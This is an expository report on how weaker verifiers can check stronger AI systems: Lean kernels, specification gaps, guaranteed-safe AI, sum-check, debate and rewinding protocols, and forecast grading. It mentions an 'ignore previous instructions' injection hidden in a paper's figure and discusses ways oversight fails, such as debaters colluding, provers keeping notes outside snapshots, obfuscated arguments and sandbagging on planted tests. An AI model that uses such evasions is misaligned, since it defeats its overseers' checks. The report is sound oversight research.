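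Many claims about the safety of AI systems resemble the second case. One input that causes a leak proves that a program can leak a password, but showing that no input ever will means covering every input, which may not be possible with a short certificate. Verifiers can check some claims of this kind with less computation by questioning the prover or by reading a mathematical proof, which can sometimes cover infinitely many cases in a few lines.

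### How a proof assistant reaches its verdict

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. A user gives the proof assistant a statement in a formal language and a proof term, which records every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the statement and accepts or rejects it.

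In Lean, a proof of "if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true" is a term that turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The term amounts to the instruction "given a proof h, take its second half and its first half, and pair them in that order". The kernel works out what each piece proves. Since h proves "p and q", its second half proves q and its first half proves p, so the pair proves "q and p". That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the term had left the halves in their original order, it would have proved "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it because that differs from the statement. The kernel checks proofs of research theorems in the same way, but their terms are far longer.

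Because the kernel's check determines whether a proof is accepted, everything that helps to write the term can be unreliable. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is about 400 lines long, while the programs that search for proofs are much larger and change constantly. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, reports that the first AI program, Logic Theorist, could prove 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. A kernel doesn't need to be more sophisticated to check proofs by today's language models than it would have needed to be to check those 38.

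Hidden instructions also have no effect on a kernel. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomedical engineering paper with a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to ignore their previous instructions and review it favourably. The text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph around it. A judge model that reads the figure may follow the instruction. A similar comment in a Lean file would not change the verdict, because the kernel processes only the statement and the term.

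Producing a proof takes more work than checking it. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to formalise and verify it (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). Formal proofs used to be too tedious to write for most projects. Cook's *Automation and Validation* points out that this changes if an AI system can supply the proof along with the result.

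### What Lean settled in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written about 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had confirmed none of the famous results. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

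For those 42 percent, a reader who trusts the kernel and agrees with the formal statement can accept the theorem without following the argument, or even being able to follow it. The model's abilities and OpenAI's commercial interests don't affect that. For the other 58 percent, readers have only a long, fluent argument from a system that may be better at mathematics than they are. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had already stated that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

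The first errors became known within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, some to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with spotting the sign error. The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the overall error rate because no one had read most of the others carefully. According to Fakti, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

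Outside mathematicians have since sampled the collection. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Other manuscripts needed corrections for flaws that invalidated their conclusions, and one mathematician couldn't understand the paper on a favourite problem of his. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

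That would have been sensible, since a reader can't tell which of the remaining proofs are sound without doing the work that the Lean proofs save. But a kernel checks only whether a theorem follows. Techno-Science points out that formalisation doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) covers a dispute over ten results that OpenAI had also released with Lean proofs in August. Mathematicians accused the company of failing to credit earlier work, a complaint that no proof checker could have settled.

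### Proving something other than what was meant

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, so there can be a specification gap between that statement and the theorem its author had in mind. Lean's conventions make such a gap easy to introduce by accident. For the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the usual answer isn't a counting number. A statement about differences may then be true for a reason unrelated to the intended theorem. A statement can also be empty because no object can satisfy its assumptions. Any conclusion then follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof.

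Such mismatches are common. Researchers had for years measured AI systems on miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and ordinary-language versions of these problems and found discrepancies in more than half. Some discrepancies made a problem easier, and others made it impossible to prove.

Still, reading statements takes much less work than reading proofs. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an account of the August release by the software company noze, notes that a sceptical reader has to examine twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument. The reader must also check the definitions behind those statements and know enough mathematics to notice a wrong one. So checking the statements still requires the expertise Plato demanded, but checking the proofs no longer does.

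The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In the preprint *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the user wanted to check is wrong.

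Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the model keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. If the written argument has a gap, the model can get its translation accepted only by departing from that argument.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. The code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure than the paper does, by a different method. Lean therefore hasn't verified either step as the paper states it, and a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's version has to check it by hand.

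This doesn't mean that the main theorem is false, and the preprint doesn't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Readers can rely on the code to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the code states it faithfully, but they can't rely on it if they want to learn from the written argument.

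Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical text faithfully in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it is a reason to distrust any tool that claims to translate everything faithfully, but people can still agree on what twelve particular statements mean.

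### Unsound kernels, extra axioms and unproved code

Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Such a bug might let someone prove a false statement. Cook considers this a small risk, since an incorrect proof would have to be wrong in exactly the way that exploits an unknown bug. He thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong theorem.

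This reasoning works for honest mistakes, which have no tendency to trigger a kernel bug. It is weaker for a system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the kernel accepts, because it will keep any faulty proof that gets through. Adding a second kernel written by different people makes it much harder for a faulty proof to pass, since the same proof would have to exploit a bug in each.

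Anyone can cheat more simply by adding an axiom, which is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. If a file contains the axiom that 0 equals 1, the kernel will accept a proof of anything. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof while a user works on the rest. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms that a given theorem uses.

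A tool called Comparator automates most of these precautions, but people still have to supply a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator confirms that the submitted theorem matches it, rejects any axioms that aren't on an approved list and runs the proof through the kernel again. Lean's public leaderboard for formalisation problems uses it to verify submissions. noze reports that OpenAI's August proofs used only the three standard axioms and that Comparator could re-check them.

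When part of a software system is proved correct, the unproved code around it can also contain errors. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the verified parts to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the systems' developers had proved correct.

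Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor, by feeding them randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof for most of its stages, had some errors, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed those, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more cases in which it produced wrong code. These results suggest that proofs remove errors from the code they cover, and that the search for remaining errors should start where the proof's coverage ends.

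### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using certificates applies them to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of the property people want the system to have. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

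For a warehouse robot, the world model could describe how the robot responds to its motors, how fast people can walk and how inaccurate the sensors can be. The specification could require that the chance of hitting someone stays below one in a million per hour. An AI system would supply a controller, along with a proof that the controller meets this limit in the model. The controller could be too complicated for anyone to understand, because the verifier would only have to check the proof.

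Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this idea. Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's 2024 plan, an AI "gatekeeper" would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to limit what other AI systems could do in a particular application.

Even when the verifier is simple, writing the world model and the specification takes judgement. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked at collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof that it would work. The proof assumed that two objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, but Cook remarks that aircraft flying so perfectly would not need collision avoidance.

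A safety proof's guarantee depends heavily on its model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, in which case the proof guarantees nothing. The overall limit is then slightly above 1 percent, about 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A stronger proof would hardly lower it. Lowering it substantially requires evidence about the model, which a proof checker can't supply.

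*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses part of this objection. It asks for a model of the world that is detailed enough for the specification and the setting, not a complete one. It allows a distribution over several models, so a guarantee need not rely on a single guess. It also recommends that, where feasible, a model be conservative, allowing for more possibilities than can really occur. The warehouse model wouldn't have to predict where anyone will walk if it allowed people to move in any direction at up to, say, four metres per second. This would cause false alarms, since the verifier would reject controllers that would have been safe around real people.

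This is a good answer for the robot, because speeds and distances capture most of what matters and physics limits both. It is much less convincing for an AI system that gives advice or writes software for millions of people. No one has a comparable limit on how readers may respond to advice, and a model that allowed for every response would rule out all advice. "Causes no serious harm" is also much harder to state formally than "stays a metre away from people".

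Developers could have an AI system learn the world model from data instead of writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic summary of their learned model as they go, so that a verifier can reason about the summary. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error such a summary introduces. But Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. People would also have to trust a trained component again, because the verifier would check every proof against the learned world model and couldn't detect errors in the model itself.

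## Interactive proofs and debate with a limited verifier

A colour-blind person can find out whether two otherwise identical pens differ in colour by questioning someone who claims to see the difference. She shows him the pens, one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If he sees two colours, he will always know. If the pens are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

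She doesn't have to see colours or trust his answers, as long as he can't find out how the coin landed. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. It has completeness c if the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least c when the prover follows the protocol. It has soundness s if no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with probability above s. Like Freivalds' bound, this guarantee covers the worst case, whereas the error rates measured for judge models are averages. In the earlier notation, J is at least c − s.

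### One round of the sum-check protocol

A verifier can also use interaction to check claims that may have no short certificate, such as the claim that no assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true. The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990. It lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial's values over all assignments of zeros and ones to its variables.

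Take g(x, y) = x²y + 2x + y. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the total is 7. An honest first round goes like this:

1. The prover claims that the total is 7.
2. The prover adds up g over both values of y, leaving x open, and sends the result, s(x) = x² + 4x + 1.
3. The verifier confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 6 = 7.
4. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes s(5) = 46. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 46, which is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.

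Suppose the prover claims 8 instead. The true s(x) would fail step 3, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as x² + 5x + 1, which gives 1 + 7 = 8. At x = 5 this equals 51, but the true value is 46, so the prover now has to defend another false claim. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false polynomial matches the true one at the random point with probability at most 2/101. The protocol keeps only remainders after division by 101, which changes none of these numbers. After the last variable, the verifier computes g once at the random point and compares the result with the prover's final claim.

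With two variables, the verifier doesn't need this protocol because it could add the four numbers itself. With 40 variables, there are more than a trillion combinations, but the verifier still needs only 40 rounds and one evaluation of g. If no variable has a power above 2 and the verifier picks from about 2⁶¹ numbers, the chance of accepting a false total is below one in ten quadrillion. To show that no assignment makes a formula true, the two parties translate the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for every assignment that makes it true and 0 for the rest. The prover then shows that the total is 0.

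Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (1992) extends this result. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Shamir showed that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check the answer to any question in PSPACE by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power.

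### Debate as a proof with two provers

This theorem doesn't carry over to most questions about AI behaviour. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), a peer-reviewed conference paper, points out that it fails when the computation includes steps that nobody can write out as a formula, such as a person's judgement. In the sum-check example, the verifier set x to 5, although x originally stood for a yes or a no. That works for a formula, which still has a value when x is 5, but not for a person's yes-or-no opinion of a contract clause.

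*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using two AI systems as provers. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If both play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas without debate it could settle only those in NP.

Suppose debater A claims that a computation of 1,048,576 steps ends in "yes", and B disagrees. A states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and B names a half that does. They repeat this on the half B named until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains. The judge checks that step. It can be a human judgement, because the judge never needs a formula for it.

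In the 2018 version, the honest debater may need unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, proportional to T log T for a task of T steps, and still beats a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to one step, and the judge reads only the parts that step depends on. The judge may have to make one human judgement, no matter how large T is. A judge could therefore check a very long contract by reading a few sentences of it.

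People often disagree, so the paper also treats a judgement as a probability. In its example, a review of research on caffeine and learning, A leaves out a study and states that 75 percent of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

This version requires that if every individual probability shifts by some small amount, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K times that amount. The average of a thousand yes-or-no answers meets this condition with a small K, but whether the number of yeses is odd doesn't, because changing a single answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with K² and not with T, but it is still enormous. The published protocol needs about 20 million samples of one judgement when K is 1. The proof was designed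 to keep this number constant as T grows, not to make it small, and a version that the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so a single debate can give the wrong verdict up to 40 percent of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. Reducing both error rates to about 1 percent takes a majority vote over roughly 130 debates.

### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator reply

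Writing out a complete argument that people could check takes a lot of work, and for some tasks it may be impossible. Debaters could save work by splitting a claim into subclaims and expanding only the disputed ones, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. Debater A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Debater B can run a quick test showing that a factor exists, but has to name the range it is in, which would mean factoring the number. Neither debater can find the flaw, so A wins with a false claim. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen on their own in debate experiments.

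In the 2025 protocol, A, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. A's reward depends on how wrong B was, and in the last round human judgement replaces B's estimates. If A divides the possible factors of a number into ten ranges without knowing which contains a factor, B can give each range a probability of 0.1. A will probably pick an empty range, where B was off by only 0.1, and at the next level B's error shrinks to about 0.01.

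Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can withstand any dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. An honest prover wins only with a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In their example, two thirds of studies found a drug effective. A sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to erase that majority, and ρ is 4. The protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, so it raises more false alarms in order to avoid false passes. The guaranteed expected reward for honesty is also small. With ρ = 4 and five levels of recursion, the theorem's formula gives 1/4,096.

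The researchers have since corrected the main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly in an earlier version. The theorem is about idealised debaters, and they leave it to future experiments to test whether training produces the strategies it describes.

### Rewinding a single prover

Every debate protocol described so far assumes that one debater argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) objects that this puts a powerful AI model on the verifier's side, although people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. The objection also applies to this report's question, because even a debate with a simple judge relies on an honest debater that is close to being the equally capable auditor the judge was supposed to replace.

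Earlier work proved that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle every computation that includes human judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore restricts its claim to robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgements change. A false output can then be supported only if more than that share of the judgements are false, and the verifier can look for false ones by spot checks. If at least 10 percent of the supporting judgements must be false, 50 random checks will miss all of them about 0.5 percent of the time.

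The prover must commit to its answers before the checks, or it could adapt each answer to the questions so far. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving a snapshot of the model and restoring it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, its work grows roughly with the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, and it needs roughly 1/ε judgements.

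The researchers tested the protocol on majority votes with up to 67 million judgements, using a simple handwritten-digit classifier in place of human judges. The verifier typically needed about 76 of these judgements to keep the risk of accepting a wrong result to one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took 12 percent of the time needed to repeat the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long. A prover that could store notes outside the snapshot would break the guarantee. The protocol doesn't rely on cryptography, which the researchers consider an advantage given claims that AI systems have refuted assumptions such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

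### When the verifier makes mistakes

These proofs treat the verifier as a program that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a preprint, make the verifier a person who questions a language model. They need two bounds for each round. One is q, the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person executes the check correctly. A false claim then passes the round with probability at most

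q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of the q̄ values falls to her chosen error rate. This keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below that rate, whatever the model replies. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of c times the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

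The preprint's worked example uses Freivalds' test of a matrix product, for which q is 1/2. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 99.15 percent of the time and the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time. Then q̄ is about 0.504, and five checks reduce the risk of a false pass to 3.3 percent, while a true claim passes at least 91 percent of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand would be an exact check, but if the person gets it right only 93.8 percent of the time, the bound on false passes is 6.2 percent, which misses the 5 percent target. A slightly easier multiplication would also have met that target, and the human error rates are assumptions. The preprint's simulations used language models in place of people.

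Random checks are much weaker if a false claim can have just one fault. The preprint's other example is a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If the schedule fails only one of 100 requirements, a random check finds the failure 1 percent of the time. Even a person who never makes a mistake would need 299 random checks to reach the 5 percent target, while checking the whole list would take 100. Sum-check and Freivalds' test avoid this problem because their algebra ensures that many of the possible questions would reveal a single error.

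### Checking without seeing the data

A company may want to prove that its AI system designed a safe drug without revealing the molecule. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements or measurements, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself or somewhat longer. The result also covers debate.

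The proof uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The prover claims that some molecule passes all the tests. A dishonest prover could pick a molecule at random and behave exactly as if it had passed. The verifier can expose this only by requesting a real test of that molecule, which requires knowing which molecule it is. So a verifier that can't be fooled this way must learn the identity of the secret molecule.

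The theorem rules out a general method, but particular cases may still be possible. Chiesa and colleagues also give a way around it, in which the laboratory digitally signs each result and the prover shows that it holds valid signed results without disclosing them. The verifier then has to trust the laboratory, but it doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust computation.

### Experiments with human and model judges

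In the 2018 debate paper, the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate over which ones to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. In later experiments, debaters who had read a long story argued over a question about it before a judge who saw only the passages they quoted. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time. With human debaters, Michael and colleagues (2023) measured 84 percent accuracy for human judges after debate and 74 percent after consultancy. With language models as debaters, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent when weaker models judged. The AI debaters in these studies are much less capable than current systems.

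*Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that judges agree more with stronger consultants and so become less accurate. A single persuasive consultant therefore helps a judge less as the capability gap between them grows.

Two newer studies measured what people believed before and after:

| Study and judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
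| COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| 2026 study, all human judges | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Consultants lowered judges' accuracy the most, from 65.5 to 52.6 percent, when they argued against judges with mainstream views.

The last row comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges in the debates started ten points lower than those in the consultancies and had more room to improve. The data do not support the paper's further claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics (p = 1.0).

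Its negative result for AI judges conflicts with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested whether debate helps a weaker model score a stronger model's answers for use in training. Scoring an answer for training and revising a belief are different tasks, so both results could be right. So far, the evidence that debate helps is stronger for human judges than for weak models, though people still misjudged roughly three in ten of the COVID-19 claims.

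### Is this plan safe?

Suppose an AI system proposes a 1,000-step plan for replacing a hospital's computer network and claims the plan is safe. The theorems apply only if that claim has a definite meaning. Doubly-efficient debate counts a claim as correct if people who examined the full argument would accept every step. If those people would overlook a danger, an honest debate will also approve the plan. The protocol would have worked as proved, and the error would come from the specification gap between "safe" and "people would accept it".

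The plan isn't a robust computation either. One dangerous step makes it unsafe, so changing a single judgement out of 1,000 can reverse the verdict. ε must then be below 0.001, and a single-prover protocol needs on the order of 1,000 judgements or more, which saves nothing over making all 1,000 directly. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against one person's mistake, but a dishonest prover still has to hide only one step. Debate suits this plan much better because an honest opponent can point to the dangerous step.

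The judge must then get that step right. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges' verdicts varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Some disputes end in a question that needs little judgement. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an argument over a large code change narrows to which version of a library is running in production. A sensor can detect the version, and a fixed check can compare it with the one the debater claimed. Other disputes end in questions that no sensor can settle, such as whether the night staff would cope with a two-hour outage.

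The proofs also assume that the provers keep to the protocol. Provers may lie in their messages, but they may not keep notes outside a snapshot or reach the judge by another route. The proofs also treat debate as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But if both debaters are copies of a model whose goal is for the plan to go ahead, neither has a reason to name the dangerous step. Finally, the proofs show that honesty is a winning strategy, but they don't show that training will find it.

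## Grading a stronger system without knowing the right answers

The judge in a debate still has to settle one disputed step. Other evaluators can grade a stronger system without judging its reasoning, even though they could not have produced the answers themselves. They can wait for the outcome, set problems whose solutions they already have, look for contradictions, or compare several systems' answers.

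### Waiting for the outcome

A short program that applies the rules of chess can tell which of two engines won a game, even if no human can beat either one, and after a few hundred games it can rank them. Aristotle's householder also judges the builder by the result. But the result of a game doesn't show which moves were good. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can easily see whether an engine won but can't find its individual mistakes.

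Grading a forecast requires a scoring rule as well as an outcome. The most common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If one system gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, they score 0.01 and 0.16 if the event happens, and 0.81 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Evaluators average over many questions because a worse forecast can get the better score on a single question. If the true chance was 0.6, for example, the system that said 0.9 would still get the better score three times in five.

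The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a rule with this feature a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, a forecaster that believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Whoever writes the rule needs to know this algebra but nothing about the events.

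The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on scores of this kind. Humans still led in February 2026, when the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark and projected that AI systems might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

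Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the July result compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had already listed this as a caveat. A newer comparison avoids the problem because people and bots forecast in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four professionals still ranked individually above every bot.

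Outcome scores measure how accurate a forecast is, but a forecaster can be accurate by copying. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the market price. In an informal analysis, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and that none reliably beat it.

The larger limitation is that many questions have no usable outcome. Some resolve too late, and although developers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, a model may have seen the answers in training. Other questions never resolve. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that he would have committed another crime if released. Similarly, if a hospital rejects a plan, nobody can check whether the plan would have caused it to lose patient records. A good record on ordinary questions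 may not carry over to conditional ones like these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

Some risk forecasts can be graded only by waiting to see whether the harm happens. Suppose a kind of network failure occurs in one hospital in 100, and one system always puts the risk at 1 percent while another puts it at 0.1 percent. Over 100 hospitals and one failure, their average Brier scores are 0.00990 and 0.00998. The second system has understated the risk tenfold, but its score is less than 1 percent worse, and even that small difference appears only after a hospital's network has failed.

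### Planting the answer

An evaluator that can't wait for the answer can choose an answer first and build the problem from it. For example, it can pick two primes of 1,000 digits each, multiply them and ask for the factors. A laptop can find and multiply such primes in seconds or minutes, but no known method could factor the product on any existing computer.

Factoring doesn't require planting, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying. Planting is more useful when the answer can't be checked so directly, as when an AI system reviews a long piece of software and reports that it has found all the faults. Suppose an evaluator hides 20 faults in the code, and the system finds 15 of them along with 25 genuine ones. If the genuine faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the system found about three quarters of them too, so there were about 33 and it missed about eight.

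That condition often fails, because people can plant only the faults they can think of. For example, a tester might delete the backup step from the hospital's plan to see whether an AI reviewer notices. If the remaining faults are subtler than the planted ones, the estimate will be too low, and it will be most misleading about dangers that only an expert would find.

Planted problems can also contain clues to their own solutions. One example is a puzzle with many yes-or-no variables and a long list of conditions. Each condition lists values for three variables, and a solution must match at least one of the three. The evaluator plants a solution by choosing a value for every variable, generating random conditions and discarding any that the solution would break. Any three variables have eight equally likely patterns of listed values, and the evaluator discards only the one that disagrees with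 the solution on all three. In the remaining seven patterns, 12 of the 21 listed values match the solution. A solver can therefore often recover the solution by counting which value is listed more often for each variable, without the reasoning that the puzzle was meant to test. A system that can recognise planted problems could also do its best only on those, or deliberately fail them, which is a form of sandbagging.

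### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning an election and, asked separately, gives a 0.5 chance that the candidate won't win. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing anything about the election.

The two forecasts add up to 1.2. A forecaster that bet at its own prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if the candidate doesn't. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the result. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when a set of forecasts breaks the laws of probability. The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. Lowering both by 0.1 improves their combined Brier score from 0.34 to 0.32 if the candidate wins, and from 0.74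 to 0.72 if not.

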